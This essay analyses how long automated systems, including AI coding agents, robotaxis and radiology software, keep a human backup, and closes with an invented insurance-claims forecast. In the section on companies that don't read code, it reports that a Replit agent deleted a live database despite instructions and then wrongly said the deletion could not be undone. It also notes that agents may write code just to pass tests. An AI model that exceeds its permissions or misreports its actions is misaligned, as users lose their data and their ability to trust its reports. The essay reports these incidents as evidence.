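In a securities filing of October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

Engineers can't have increased their careful reading by the same factor. If an engineer spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024, reading 45 times as much at the same speed would take 45 hours a day. Engineers must be reading faster, leaving much of the checking to software, or not reading some of the code at all. The filing's 90% figure covers who wrote the code, so it doesn't show what share was merged without review.

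An increase in code also doesn't mean a proportional increase in progress. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) mentions a METR study that suggested AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. A doubling would be a large effect, but far smaller than a 45-fold increase.

In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. People supervised the work Claude led.

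Research is harder to hand over than code because automatic tests can't determine whether an idea is worth pursuing. In November 2026, METR added some tasks that need this kind of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes fast progress overall.

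### Companies that don't read the code

StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, set up a small team in July 2025 under the rule that people neither write nor review code. The developer Simon Willison described its method in February 2026. The team writes descriptions of what users should be able to do, which serve as tests, and hides them from the coding agents so the agents can't write code just to pass them. It then runs the software against imitations of services such as Slack. Willison's account doesn't include a failure rate, so it doesn't establish how well the method works.

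In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to change nothing without permission. It also told him, wrongly, that the deletion couldn't be undone. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which protects the live data even if an agent ignores its instructions.

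Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he had not written a line of its code. Within days, the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change the site's database, which held about 1.5 million access keys and 35,000 email addresses. Schlicht's remark doesn't prove that nobody had read the code, but a competent reviewer would probably have noticed that the database's access rules were missing.

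Neither case gives a rate of failure. People who write and review their own code also delete databases and leave them open.

### What tests, staged release and rollback can replace

Automatic tests can replace a reviewer's check that the software still does what it did before. They are less useful for new features if the agent writes the tests too, because the same misunderstanding can affect both the code and the tests. In Amplifying's second count, 62.5% of Codex's changes and 47.5% of Claude Code's touched the tests. StrongDM's hidden descriptions are meant to avoid this problem.

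Staged release and rollback limit the damage from faults that the tests miss. Fitz described how IMVU did this in 2009:

1. Send the new version to a small share of the machines.
2. Wait a minute, then compare errors and computer load with the figures from before the change.
3. If they are clearly worse, restore the old version automatically.
4. Otherwise, release the change everywhere and watch for another five minutes.

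Suppose a service handles a million requests an hour and sends 1% of them to the new version. A fault that breaks one request in 1,000 causes about 10 failures in the first hour, instead of 1,000 with a full release. But a fault that breaks one request in 10 million would take about six weeks to appear, so the new version would be released to everyone before then.

Staged release also misses most security flaws, because ordinary users don't trigger them. A database left open to the public, for example, doesn't raise the error rate until someone finds it. Tests have the same weakness, since they usually check that authorized users can get in, and they still pass if unauthorized users can too. Rollback can remove the flaw but can't recover data that someone has already copied.

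Rollback restores the old program but not lost data, which has to come from a backup. A company that makes a backup every night can lose up to a day of its customers' work. The damage is worse if a fault corrupts a few records a day and the company takes a month to notice, because two weeks of backups won't contain a clean copy. Rollback itself fails if the change converted stored data to a new format that the old program can't read.

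The inspection formula from factory work shows how this affects the case for review. Suppose a review costs $50 and the reviewer catches half of the faults. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Fault | Share of changes | Cost of one fault | Value of review per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug, slow to undo | 5% | $10,000 | $250 |
| Ordinary bug, with staged release and rollback | 5% | $500 | $12.50 |
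| Leak of customer data | 0.1% | $1 million | $500 |

When changes can be rolled back, ordinary bugs no longer justify a $50 review, although the agent makes just as many of them. Catching leaks is still worth ten times what the review costs, even though leaks are 50 times rarer. The company would do best to let agents merge most changes without review and keep reviewers for code that handles logins, payments or stored data.

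Sorting the changes correctly is the difficult part. A small edit can remove an access rule without looking dangerous, and if the company relies on the agent to flag risky changes, the ones it misses won't go to a reviewer.

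## What predicts the length of the gap

One software project may review every change an agent submits, while another accepts the same agent's changes without review. Fields differ even more. Free web translation never had a human backup, while the Victoria line still has a driver on every train after 58 years of automatic driving. No single feature of a task explains all these differences. The best-supported predictor is how far the operator can narrow the operating domain, though concerns about who is responsible for errors can keep a person in place even when the technology is ready.

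### The completed table

The table covers the main dated cases, from the first supervised use in real work to the first unsupervised service open to the public. It omits demonstrations, paid services and single unsupervised cases because few tasks have firm dates for them.

| Task and operating domain | First supervised use | First unsupervised public service | Gap | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
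| Lifts, small buildings | None | 1890s | About zero | Nearly all trips |
| Lifts, busy US offices | 1924–26 | 1950 | 24–26 years | Nearly all trips |
| Metro, Lille | None | 1983 | Zero | All trains |
| Metro, Paris line 1 | By 1990 | 2011 | At least 21 years | All trains |
| Metro, Victoria line | 1968 | Open | More than 58 years | None |
| Robotaxis, Phoenix (Waymo) | April 2017 | October 2020 | 3.5 years | 96–98% of rides (California, 2026) |
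| Robotaxis, Tampa (Waymo) | None with public riders | September 2026 (open to anyone in October) | Zero | Unknown |
| Customers' cars (Tesla) | October 2020 | Open | More than 6 years | None |
| Clear chest X-rays, Europe | By March 2021 | Unconfirmed | Unknown | 8% of films (Danish test) |
| Screening mammograms, Germany | 2019 | Open | About 7 years or more | None |
| Diabetic eye screening, US | None recorded | 2018 | About zero | Unknown |
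| Ordinary weather forecasts, Canada | None recorded | 1977 | About zero | 49% of the office's words (1982) |
| Weather alerts, Canada | 2005–2024 | Open at last report | About 2 years or more | None |
| Free web translation | None | 1997 | Zero | All text |
| Moving shelves (Amazon) | None recorded | By 2012 | About zero | Unknown |
| Picking parcels (Plus One) | None recorded | By about 2019 | About zero | 36% of picks (early site) |
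| Picking from shelves (Amazon) | October 2024 | Open | More than 2 years | 72% of requests received (2025) |
| Agents' pull requests | March 2024 | By July 2025 | At most 16 months | 12–55% of merged changes (2026) |

Eight of the 18 gaps are about zero, but those tasks weren't necessarily easy to automate. The main measure excludes the years of engineering that Lille's metro needed before it carried passengers.

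### Seven predictors and the observed order

Among the closed gaps, the shortest were for web translation, weather forecasts, shelf transport, eye screening and the Lille metro, all at about zero. Next, in increasing order, were code, robotaxis, Paris line 1 and office lifts. The Victoria line's gap is longer than any of these. The gaps for mammograms, customers' cars and shelf picking are still open, so they will end up longer than they are now.

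Each predictor implies its own order. These orders are judgements, because nobody seems to have scored the tasks on a common scale.

| Predictor | Predicted order, shortest gap first | Case that fits worst |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm from the worst error | Shelf transport, web translation, code, radiology, robotaxis, metros | Lille metro (zero) |
| Errors that people can undo | Code, warehouse robots, translation, radiology, driving, lifts and metros | Lifts in small buildings (about zero) |
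| Time to ask for help | Radiology, translation, code, warehouse robots, metros and lifts, cars | Mammograms (open after about 7 years) |
| Output that is cheap to check | Warehouse robots, code, driving, translation, mammograms | Free web translation (zero) |
| Narrow operating domain | Metros and lifts, shelf transport, weather forecasts, robotaxis, shelf picking, customers' cars, web translation | Victoria line (open after 58 years) |
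| Clear liability | Web translation, warehouses, metros and lifts, robotaxis, customers' cars, radiology | Victoria line |
| Backup that costs a lot relative to the task | Web translation, robotaxis, office lifts, code, radiology, metros | Office lifts (24–26 years) |

Every predictor has at least one bad miss. Comparisons within a field are more informative, because they hold more of the other features constant.

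### Harm, and whether people can undo it

The amount of harm a failure could cause is a poor predictor, on its own, of how long the gap lasts across different fields. Experts convened in 2023 by the ITF, an intergovernmental transport body, pointed out that a major rail failure could be far worse than the failure of one road vehicle, so people might tolerate fewer faults in automated trains. Yet Lille had driverless trains 37 years before Phoenix had driverless taxis open to everyone.

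The evidence within software is better. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, tracked agents' pull requests on GitHub. In projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged unreviewed, compared with 41% of refactorings (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. The rates for changes written by people ranged only from 8% to 14%. Maintainers seem to be using risk to decide which of agents' changes to review, since a bad test seldom reaches users directly.

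Teams don't consistently review AI-written code changes, even when the risk of a mistake is high. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examined changes to both a program and the files that control how it runs on a company's servers. A mistake in such a change could take the whole service down, but between 43% and 56% of those made by AI agents had no outside review, and they typically merged within about half an hour. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that about 80% of AI-co-authored changes from people with no prior ownership of the code went in without explicit review. When people without ownership write the code themselves, they get more feedback than anyone else.

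The contrast between small and mature projects is also less clear than a theory based on harm implies. Mature projects more often review every agent change, but *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests to popular projects. AI agents did all the recorded reviewing on most of the others, so the records show a person taking part in only 16% of the total. Some maintainers will have read the code without leaving a comment.

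It is hard to test whether the ability to undo an error matters separately from the harm it does, because most of the irreversible errors in the table are also the most harmful. Rollback does weaken the case for reviewing ordinary code changes. But maintainers are especially careful when agents delete code, even though version control keeps a copy of the deleted lines. Amazon's shelf-picking robot also still has a human backup, even though someone can pick up a dropped bottle.

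### Time to ask for help

Breast screening is among the slowest tasks to lose its human backup. It should have been among the first, because a mammogram can wait for a radiologist, so a machine could refer difficult cases. But that delay also gives radiologists time to check every mammogram.

The time a human has to respond to a problem predicts the kind of backup better than it predicts how long the backup lasts. If a machine can stop safely, as a warehouse robot or a taxi on a quiet street usually can, on-call help can replace live monitoring. Stopping on a freeway is more dangerous, which may be one reason Waymo began public freeway rides five years after it started driverless service on Phoenix's streets.

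Time pressure can even be a reason to remove the human backup. Canada's weather service wants to stop reviewing translated alerts partly because a two-minute delay matters during a tornado.

### How cheaply someone can check the output

If failures are obvious, developers can count them quickly and show that the system is ready. This fits parcel picking, which lost its human backup sooner than mammography. But obvious failures also make human checking easier to keep up, which could lengthen the gap. Free web translation doesn't fit the pattern, because it runs without a human backup even though most of its users can't check the output against the original.

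Evidence from software is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged relatively few of the agents' changes that added functions or refactored code, and suggested that these take more effort to validate. The differences in acceptance rates between types of change shrank as projects got older. But a project can accept a change without checking it, and Agarwal's team found that merged refactorings were less likely to have been reviewed than merged bug fixes. Some projects may therefore reject work that is hard to check while others merge it without review.

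### Narrow operating domains

Amazon's warehouses offer one of the cleanest comparisons because the same company uses two kinds of robot, is responsible for both, and loses little when either makes a mistake. The robots that carry shelves work on restricted floors, with markings that make the location of everything known, and they had no recorded period of supervision. The robots that pick items from those shelves have to deal with whatever is in a crowded compartment, and they still have a human backup.

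Similarly, in radiology, ChestLink and Vara's software have permission to report only scans that they classify as clearly normal. A missed cancer on one of those scans does as much harm as a missed cancer on any other, so a difference in harm per error can't explain the rule. This is evidence only about permission, since it is unclear whether any hospital uses ChestLink without a radiologist.

Narrowing the domain also helps explain when two of the longest gaps ended. Office lifts lost their operators after engineers added safe automatic doors, and Paris line 1 lost its drivers after RATP added platform doors. The Victoria line still has no platform doors, so it is a weaker counterexample than it first appears. Web translation is harder to explain this way because it accepts any text. It could run without a human backup because its users tolerated errors.

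The shorter gaps in Waymo's later cities need a different explanation. In Phoenix, Waymo took 35 months from removing the driver to letting anyone ride. In Tampa, it was still preparing to remove the driver on 8 July 2026. Less than two months later, it began admitting members of the public (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and in October it opened the service to anyone. A crash is as harmful and irreversible in Tampa as in Phoenix, the same company answers for it, and a specialist at the wheel still costs a full wage. But the software had changed, and Waymo had more evidence from similar streets. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) calls removing the driver "routine". The company also says that each new city needs fewer local adjustments, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. Evidence that carries over from one place to another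 isn't among the seven predictors, but it made more difference here than any of them.

Local law could be a confounder. Electrek credits Texas's relaxed rules for Waymo's expansion there, but tests with safety drivers had begun in Dallas by July 2025 (Dallas Innovates, *Waymo Robotaxis To Go Fully Autonomous in Dallas in ‘Coming Weeks’*), about 13 months before anyone could order a ride. Waymo took less time in Tampa, Florida. In San Diego, it received its final approval only in August 2026 (Aere, 2026, *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*), and public rides began less than two weeks later, at the same time as in Denver and Tampa. Waymo may have held back the other two launches to announce all three together, but permission doesn't seem to have determined the length of the gap.

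### Who answers for errors

Under the American health rule, a hospital must have a translator review a machine-translated consent form, though the patient can use the same software at home without a review. The text, the software and the possible injury are the same, and only the party responsible for the translation differs. This is the strongest evidence that responsibility alone can determine whether a human check is kept.

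The contrast between chat messages and contracts is weaker evidence because contracts also have more money at stake. Similarly, the maintainers of a mature software project answer to many users but also have colleagues who can review the code.

Liability is also consistent with the difference between robotaxis and customers' cars. A robotaxi company is responsible for its cars with or without a safety driver, whereas a carmaker that tells owners they can stop watching the road takes on responsibility that the owners had before. But clear responsibility isn't enough to end the use of a human backup. The Victoria line's operator is responsible for its trains with or without drivers, and it still keeps drivers on them.

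### What the backup costs

An expensive backup gives a company a reason to remove it, but doesn't make removal possible. Office lift operators were paid full wages for the 24 to 26 years they stayed. A metro driver's wage is spread over a trainload of passengers, so London has less to gain from removing its drivers than a taxi company does.

Once the technology works, cost is a better predictor of how long the human backup stays. Otis's automatic lifts paid for themselves within months, and owners bought them. Radiology software would save a hospital only three or four minutes per clear film, and hospitals have been slow to adopt it. When a translation is free and nobody would have paid for it, any human review costs more than the translation is worth.

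Extra reviewers may also have little effect on whether a project merges an agent's code, though they might still improve it. In a study of 25,264 agent pull requests described by Help Net Security, projects merged 81.2% of those handled by one person and 80.3% of those handled by several.

### Average accuracy as a rival explanation

The most accurate systems are not always the first to lose their human backups. Free web translation went public when its output was often hard to read, but the Dutch hospital that tested ChestLink still has a doctor check every result. Even within medicine, American regulators let IDx-DR work alone although it missed a larger share of disease in its main trial than ChestLink did in tests.

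AI's accuracy hasn't reduced the demand for radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has hired 55% more radiologists since Hinton's 2016 forecast, according to Prospect.

Accuracy still matters for a given task. Machine translations of aircraft manuals were too poor to be useful even with an editor, and Waymo couldn't have removed its drivers with its 2012 software. But 90% accuracy can be enough for one use and dangerous for another, so comparisons across fields have to start from the error rate each use requires.

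### Whether safety limits the speed of adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a general theory of these delays. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and adopting those products, and argue that each has its own limit on how fast it can happen. A sudden improvement in methods therefore needn't suddenly change how people work.

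Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety limits how quickly high-stakes tasks are automated, because complex models can fail in conditions that nobody thought to test. Epic, a medical software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool was partly predicting something the doctor already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of algorithms that make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

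The development of self-driving cars can be described as a loop. Better software lets a car drive in more realistic conditions, which produces better data, which improves the software. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, went through a similar loop in hours because losing a simulated game has no consequences. Cars took more than two decades because each round of testing could be only a little larger than the last without putting people at risk. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), the researcher Ajeya Cotra splits this limit into two parts: developers have to wait for real failures to learn from, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

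The strongest reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it installs a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

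It also disputes the lesson from self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades of testing may reflect how inefficiently past software learned from data. Future systems might need far less data.

Most of the reply's examples are of supervised use. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look for problems in a treatment plan still decides on the treatment, so the 76% is evidence of how fast a supervised tool can spread, but not of when it can be used without the doctor. Code is a better example for the AI Futures Project, because some small projects and companies stopped reviewing agents' work within months. Users willing to take risks have less influence when they need a licence. Cruise, for example, moved quickly, and California suspended its permits.

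The two sides are partly describing different dates. The first unsupervised service can start as soon as the boldest operator gets permission, but most of the work becomes unsupervised only when other operators follow. London was still running its trains with drivers 43 years after Lille opened its driverless metro.

Lille and diabetic eye screening show that high stakes don't always lead to a long delay. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits the record best in the narrower form they use for cars, which concerns tasks that are hard to simulate and in which errors have serious consequences. Waymo's later cities suggest that the slow loop doesn't have to restart in every new place.

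### Few cases and flexible dates

No quantitative study seems to compare the length of the gap across fields. Narayanan and Kapoor call for more empirical work on the delay between innovation and adoption. The closest measurements each cover a single field.

Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, measured how long agents' pull requests waited before a project merged or closed them. The analysis splits the variation in waiting times into differences between projects and differences within them:

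share due to the project = variance between projects ÷ (variance between projects + variance within projects)

The share was 39% across 392 projects, after adjusting for the agent, the change, and project features such as popularity, size and age. In 280 projects with enough pull requests of both kinds, the variance between projects was 1.76 times as large for agents' changes as for people's. Much of the delay therefore depends on something about the project that the usual measures of maturity don't capture. But a change can wait for days without anyone reading it, so waiting time isn't the same as supervision.

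With 18 cases and seven predictors, a statistical model could support almost any explanation. The predictors are also linked, because harmful errors tend to be irreversible and to attract liability rules. The results depend just as much on the choice of cases. Applying the Kaplan–Meier method to the nine gaps in the table that are neither zero nor unknown gives a median of about 21 years. Adding four more self-driving services (Cruise, Baidu, Aurora and Tesla's robotaxis) lowers the median to 4.5 years. Neither figure is a typical gap for automation in general. The cases are also famous, so the sample mostly leaves out abandoned products that never lost their human backup.

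Definitions can change the results too. Waymo's gap in Phoenix ranges from less than two years to nearly 12, depending on which event marks the start.

For code, even the direction of the trend is uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the rate for changes written by people. Amplifying found that 54.5% had no human reviewer in summer 2025. The samples and the rules for who counts as a reviewer differ. In the average project that Agarwal's team studied, 34.5% of agents' merged changes had no human review. In another 40.1%, the only human who took part was the developer whose account submitted the change. If that developer doesn't count as a reviewer, the unreviewed share rises to 74.6%.

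## Forecasting the gap for a new kind of work

So few gaps have closed that nobody can look up how long a new task will keep its human backup. But a forecaster can estimate each part of the wait separately and add the estimates together.

### The steps

1. Fix the task, the operating domain and the end point. "Automating insurance" is too vague to have a date.
2. Estimate how often the system fails without human corrections, and how often it may fail once nobody checks it. Both rates must count the same kind of failure.
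3. Estimate the pace of improvement in nines per year, and use the years-left formula.
4. Add the time to test a version that the developers have stopped changing.
5. Add the time that regulators, insurers and lawyers will still need after the test.
6. Ask whether the system could work alone sooner on the clearest cases.

Some of this work can overlap. Developers can run silent trials while they improve the system, but a major update makes earlier results less relevant, so the final test usually has to wait until the major updates are done. Talks about permission and liability can start on the first day. If the talks take two years and the system also needs two years of improvement, the talks add no time to the total.

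The carmakers' missed dates and Hinton's forecast for radiology show the danger of skipping steps. Good driving under supervision didn't show how much more reliable the cars had to become to drive without it. In radiology, even with accurate software, someone still had to decide who would sign the report.

### A worked forecast for insurance claims

Some insurers already let software settle some claims alone. According to Lemonade's *Form 10-K*, the American insurer automated roughly 55% of its claims from start to finish at the end of 2025. Its claims bot sends a claim to an employee if the bot isn't authorised to settle it or detects a possible problem. Insurance Post's *ManyPets sends all claims through AI agent* reports that 55% of claims at the pet insurer ManyPets also involve no human.

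This forecast is for an imaginary insurer that is further behind. Its agent recommends a decision on every home-contents claim under $2,000, and an employee must approve each one. The gap ends when the agent routinely pays or refuses these claims without approval. The paces come from the earlier estimates for AI agents, and the other inputs are invented.

| Input | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
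|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's present error rate | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Highest error rate the insurer will accept | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Nines gained per year | 0.84 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Claims per day | 500 | 50 | 10 |
| Permission time left after the test | None | 6 months | 2 years |

An agent that only just meets the 1% limit would usually fail a test of that limit, so suppose the developers aim for 0.5%. Going from 4% to 0.5% is a gain of 0.9 nines, which takes 1.8 years at the middle pace.

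The insurer then needs to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. A test of about 1,950 claims that allows up to 12 errors would do this, and an agent with a 0.5% error rate would pass it about four times in five. At 50 claims a day, the test takes 39 days. If customers get another three months to dispute decisions, this stage takes just over four months. Adding six months for permission brings the whole wait to 2.7 years, until about August 2029.

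### Which input moves the date most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Input changed | Wait at favourable value | Wait at unfavourable value |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable error rate | 2.0 years | 4.5 years |
| Permission time | 2.2 years | 4.2 years |
| Pace of improvement | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |
| Present error rate | 2.1 years | 3.3 years |
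| Claims per day | 2.6 years | 3.1 years |

The acceptable error rate matters most here because the high end of its range is ten times the low end. But a mistake of the same proportion matters more for the pace, since halving the pace adds 1.8 years and halving the acceptable error rate adds only about 0.7.

The insurer can narrow the widest range itself by auditing a sample of its employees' past decisions to learn what error rate it accepts now. The experience of Lemonade and ManyPets also suggests that permission may take less than two years, at least for simple claims.

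The wait would be about 7 months if every input took its favourable value, and about 11 years if every input took its unfavourable one. Either extreme would be surprising if the inputs were independent, but some may be correlated. For example, a regulator who insists on a very low error rate may also be the slowest to give permission.

### Starting with the clearest claims

With selective autonomy, where the agent works alone only on claims it is confident about, the human backup could end earlier for those claims. Suppose the agent is confident about 40% of the small claims and gets 1% of those wrong, compared with 4% overall. It then has to halve its error rate, an improvement of 0.3 of a nine, to reach 0.5%. The test takes longer because only 20 claims a day qualify, but the total wait falls from 2.7 years to 1.6.

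With a poor confidence signal, the agent might get 3% of its confident decisions wrong. The wait would then be 2.6 years, so the insurer would gain almost nothing by starting with those claims.

The evidence on such signals is mixed. In the medical audits described earlier, agents' confidence was a weak guide to whether they were right. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models were generally better at telling their successes from their failures in simulated airline customer service, a task closer to claims handling. But wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation in those tests, and paying the right amount is the main part of settling a claim.

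The insurer could also divide the work by who suffers from a mistake. A wrong payment costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal hurts the customer. If the agent approved claims alone but sent every refusal to an employee, the insurer would bear most of the cost of the agent's unchecked errors.

### Whether a new field is like a new city

A general AI model may start a new job with a lower failure rate than earlier specialised software did, or improve faster. Patel made a case for this in his October 2025 interview with Karpathy. Since general models already have the basic common sense that self-driving teams had to build, putting one to work in a new field might be like taking a working robotaxi to a new city, "hard but not like a 10-year-long task". He added that running another copy of a model costs far less than building another car.

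Karpathy accepted the point about cost and expected software to spread much faster than anything physical. He was less convinced that common sense comes without extra work, because the models still make mistakes and have many gaps.

He also rejected the idea that driving was slow to automate only because its mistakes are unusually serious, since a flaw in production software could leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. Patel then pointed out that human drivers make a mistake about once every seven years, but a coding agent would do seven years' worth of work much sooner. Even a very low error rate per task could therefore mean frequent disasters.

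Karpathy objected to treating self-driving as finished, because robotaxis were few and unprofitable, and companies had moved their human helpers out of sight. He would call the job done when people no longer need a driving licence. He expected agents to take about a decade to be able to work like an employee or an intern.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, replied that Waymo already "works great" and that "the economics will get there". He thought a decade was far too long a forecast for useful agents and suggested people might start getting a lot of value from them across a variety of tasks in 2026.

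### What happened in 2026

Expanding to new cities turned out to be quick, as Waymo's launch in Tampa showed. Waymo opened its Tampa and San Antonio services to everyone on the same day.

A self-driving car keeps most of its reliability when it moves from Phoenix to Tampa, but a general model's reliability has to be built up in each new kind of work. Google's Gemini, for example, was less than 90% reliable when Plus One tried it on its crew chiefs' difficult cases. Patel seems to be right that general models remove years of groundwork, and Karpathy that most of the nines, each a tenfold cut in errors, are still to come. The forecast therefore starts from a lower error rate but doesn't assume that the rate will fall faster.

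The small reliability gains that Rabanser and colleagues measured are limited evidence for Karpathy's view of the pace too.

Karpathy is right that the worst software errors can do serious harm, as when Moltbook left a database exposed. But many code changes can't do much damage, and he himself made an exception for casual projects. A forecaster should therefore set a separate required failure rate for each kind of change, such as one for a weekend game and another for a bank's login page.

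Karpathy's doubts about the economics still hold. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). The division contains other businesses, so Waymo's own loss is unclear. Hubbard found that Waymo's mileage in California rose 18% from the previous quarter while its rides there fell 3%. The share of miles driven without a rider rose from 41% to 48%. The $126 billion valuation suggests that investors share Mowshowitz's optimism, but it isn't evidence of a profit.

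Karpathy was also right that people remain involved, but he may have overestimated their role, since few Waymo rides in California stop for remote help.

Mowshowitz cited a projection that Waymo would give perhaps 1.5 million rides a week by the end of 2026. The headline of Herger's September post put Waymo's trips at 4 million a month, or about 920,000 a week, but with a question mark. If that was right, Waymo would have had to grow by more than 60% in four months to meet the projection.

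Karpathy's forecast of a decade already looks too long for some narrow jobs, since agents settle insurance claims and projects merge agents' code with no recorded reviewer. It may still be about right for an agent that can take over a whole job, which is what he had in mind.

### Learning from unfinished cases

A forecaster can check an estimate against similar tasks, including those that still have a human backup. The simplest method assumes that every open gap has the same chance of closing each year:

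closing rate = number of gaps that closed ÷ total years of supervised operation observed

The five self-driving services that removed their drivers took about 14.7 years in total to do so, or 2.9 years on average, counting Tesla's robotaxis as 0.9 years. Tesla customers' cars have added 6.2 years of supervised driving and are still supervised. Including them gives a rate of 5 ÷ 20.9, or 0.24 gaps closed per year, and raises the average gap to 4.2 years.

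The chance that an open gap closes within the next *t* years is

1 − e^(−rate × *t*)

At this rate, a gap has a 38% chance of closing within two years, and half of the gaps close within 2.9 years. The claims forecast of 2.7 years is close to that, but claims and cars are so different that the match is weak support.

A constant rate also implies that a task people have supervised for six years is as likely to become unsupervised in the next year as one that began last month. That is probably too optimistic for the older task, because the gaps that are easiest to close tend to close first.

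The Kaplan–Meier curve doesn't need this assumption. If *S*(*t*) is the share of gaps still open after *t* years, a gap open at year *s* has an *S*(*t*) ÷ *S*(*s*) chance of still being open at year *t*. In the invented five-task example, 80% of gaps were open after year 4 and 27% after year 12. A task still supervised at year 6 therefore has a one-in-three chance of being supervised after year 12.

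Abandoned projects need to be treated separately from unfinished ones. Argo AI closed before it could permanently remove its backup drivers. Treating it as an ordinary unfinished case would assume it was as likely to succeed as the companies that carried on. It is safer to forecast three outcomes: the company has removed the backup, still uses it, or has abandoned the project.

### Why a forecast needs two dates

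Many years can pass between the first unsupervised use of a system and the point where most of the work is unsupervised, even if the system works well. Mowshowitz roughly estimated that Americans take 100 million taxi and ride-hailing trips a week. Even at 920,000 rides a week, Waymo would have had about 1% of that market nearly six years after it opened its driverless service to the public.

The insurer in the example also needs two dates. If small contents claims make up 60% of all its claims, an agent that handles 40% of them on its own covers only 24% of the total. It would have to handle more than 83% of the small claims on its own to cover over half of all claims.

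With the middle inputs, the agent would handle its first claims unsupervised in about July 2028, if the confidence signal is good. It would handle a majority of claims unsupervised in about August 2029 at the earliest, when it is ready for nearly all the small ones. If small claims were only 40% of the total, the agent couldn't reach a majority without taking on other kinds of claim, and each kind would need its own forecast.
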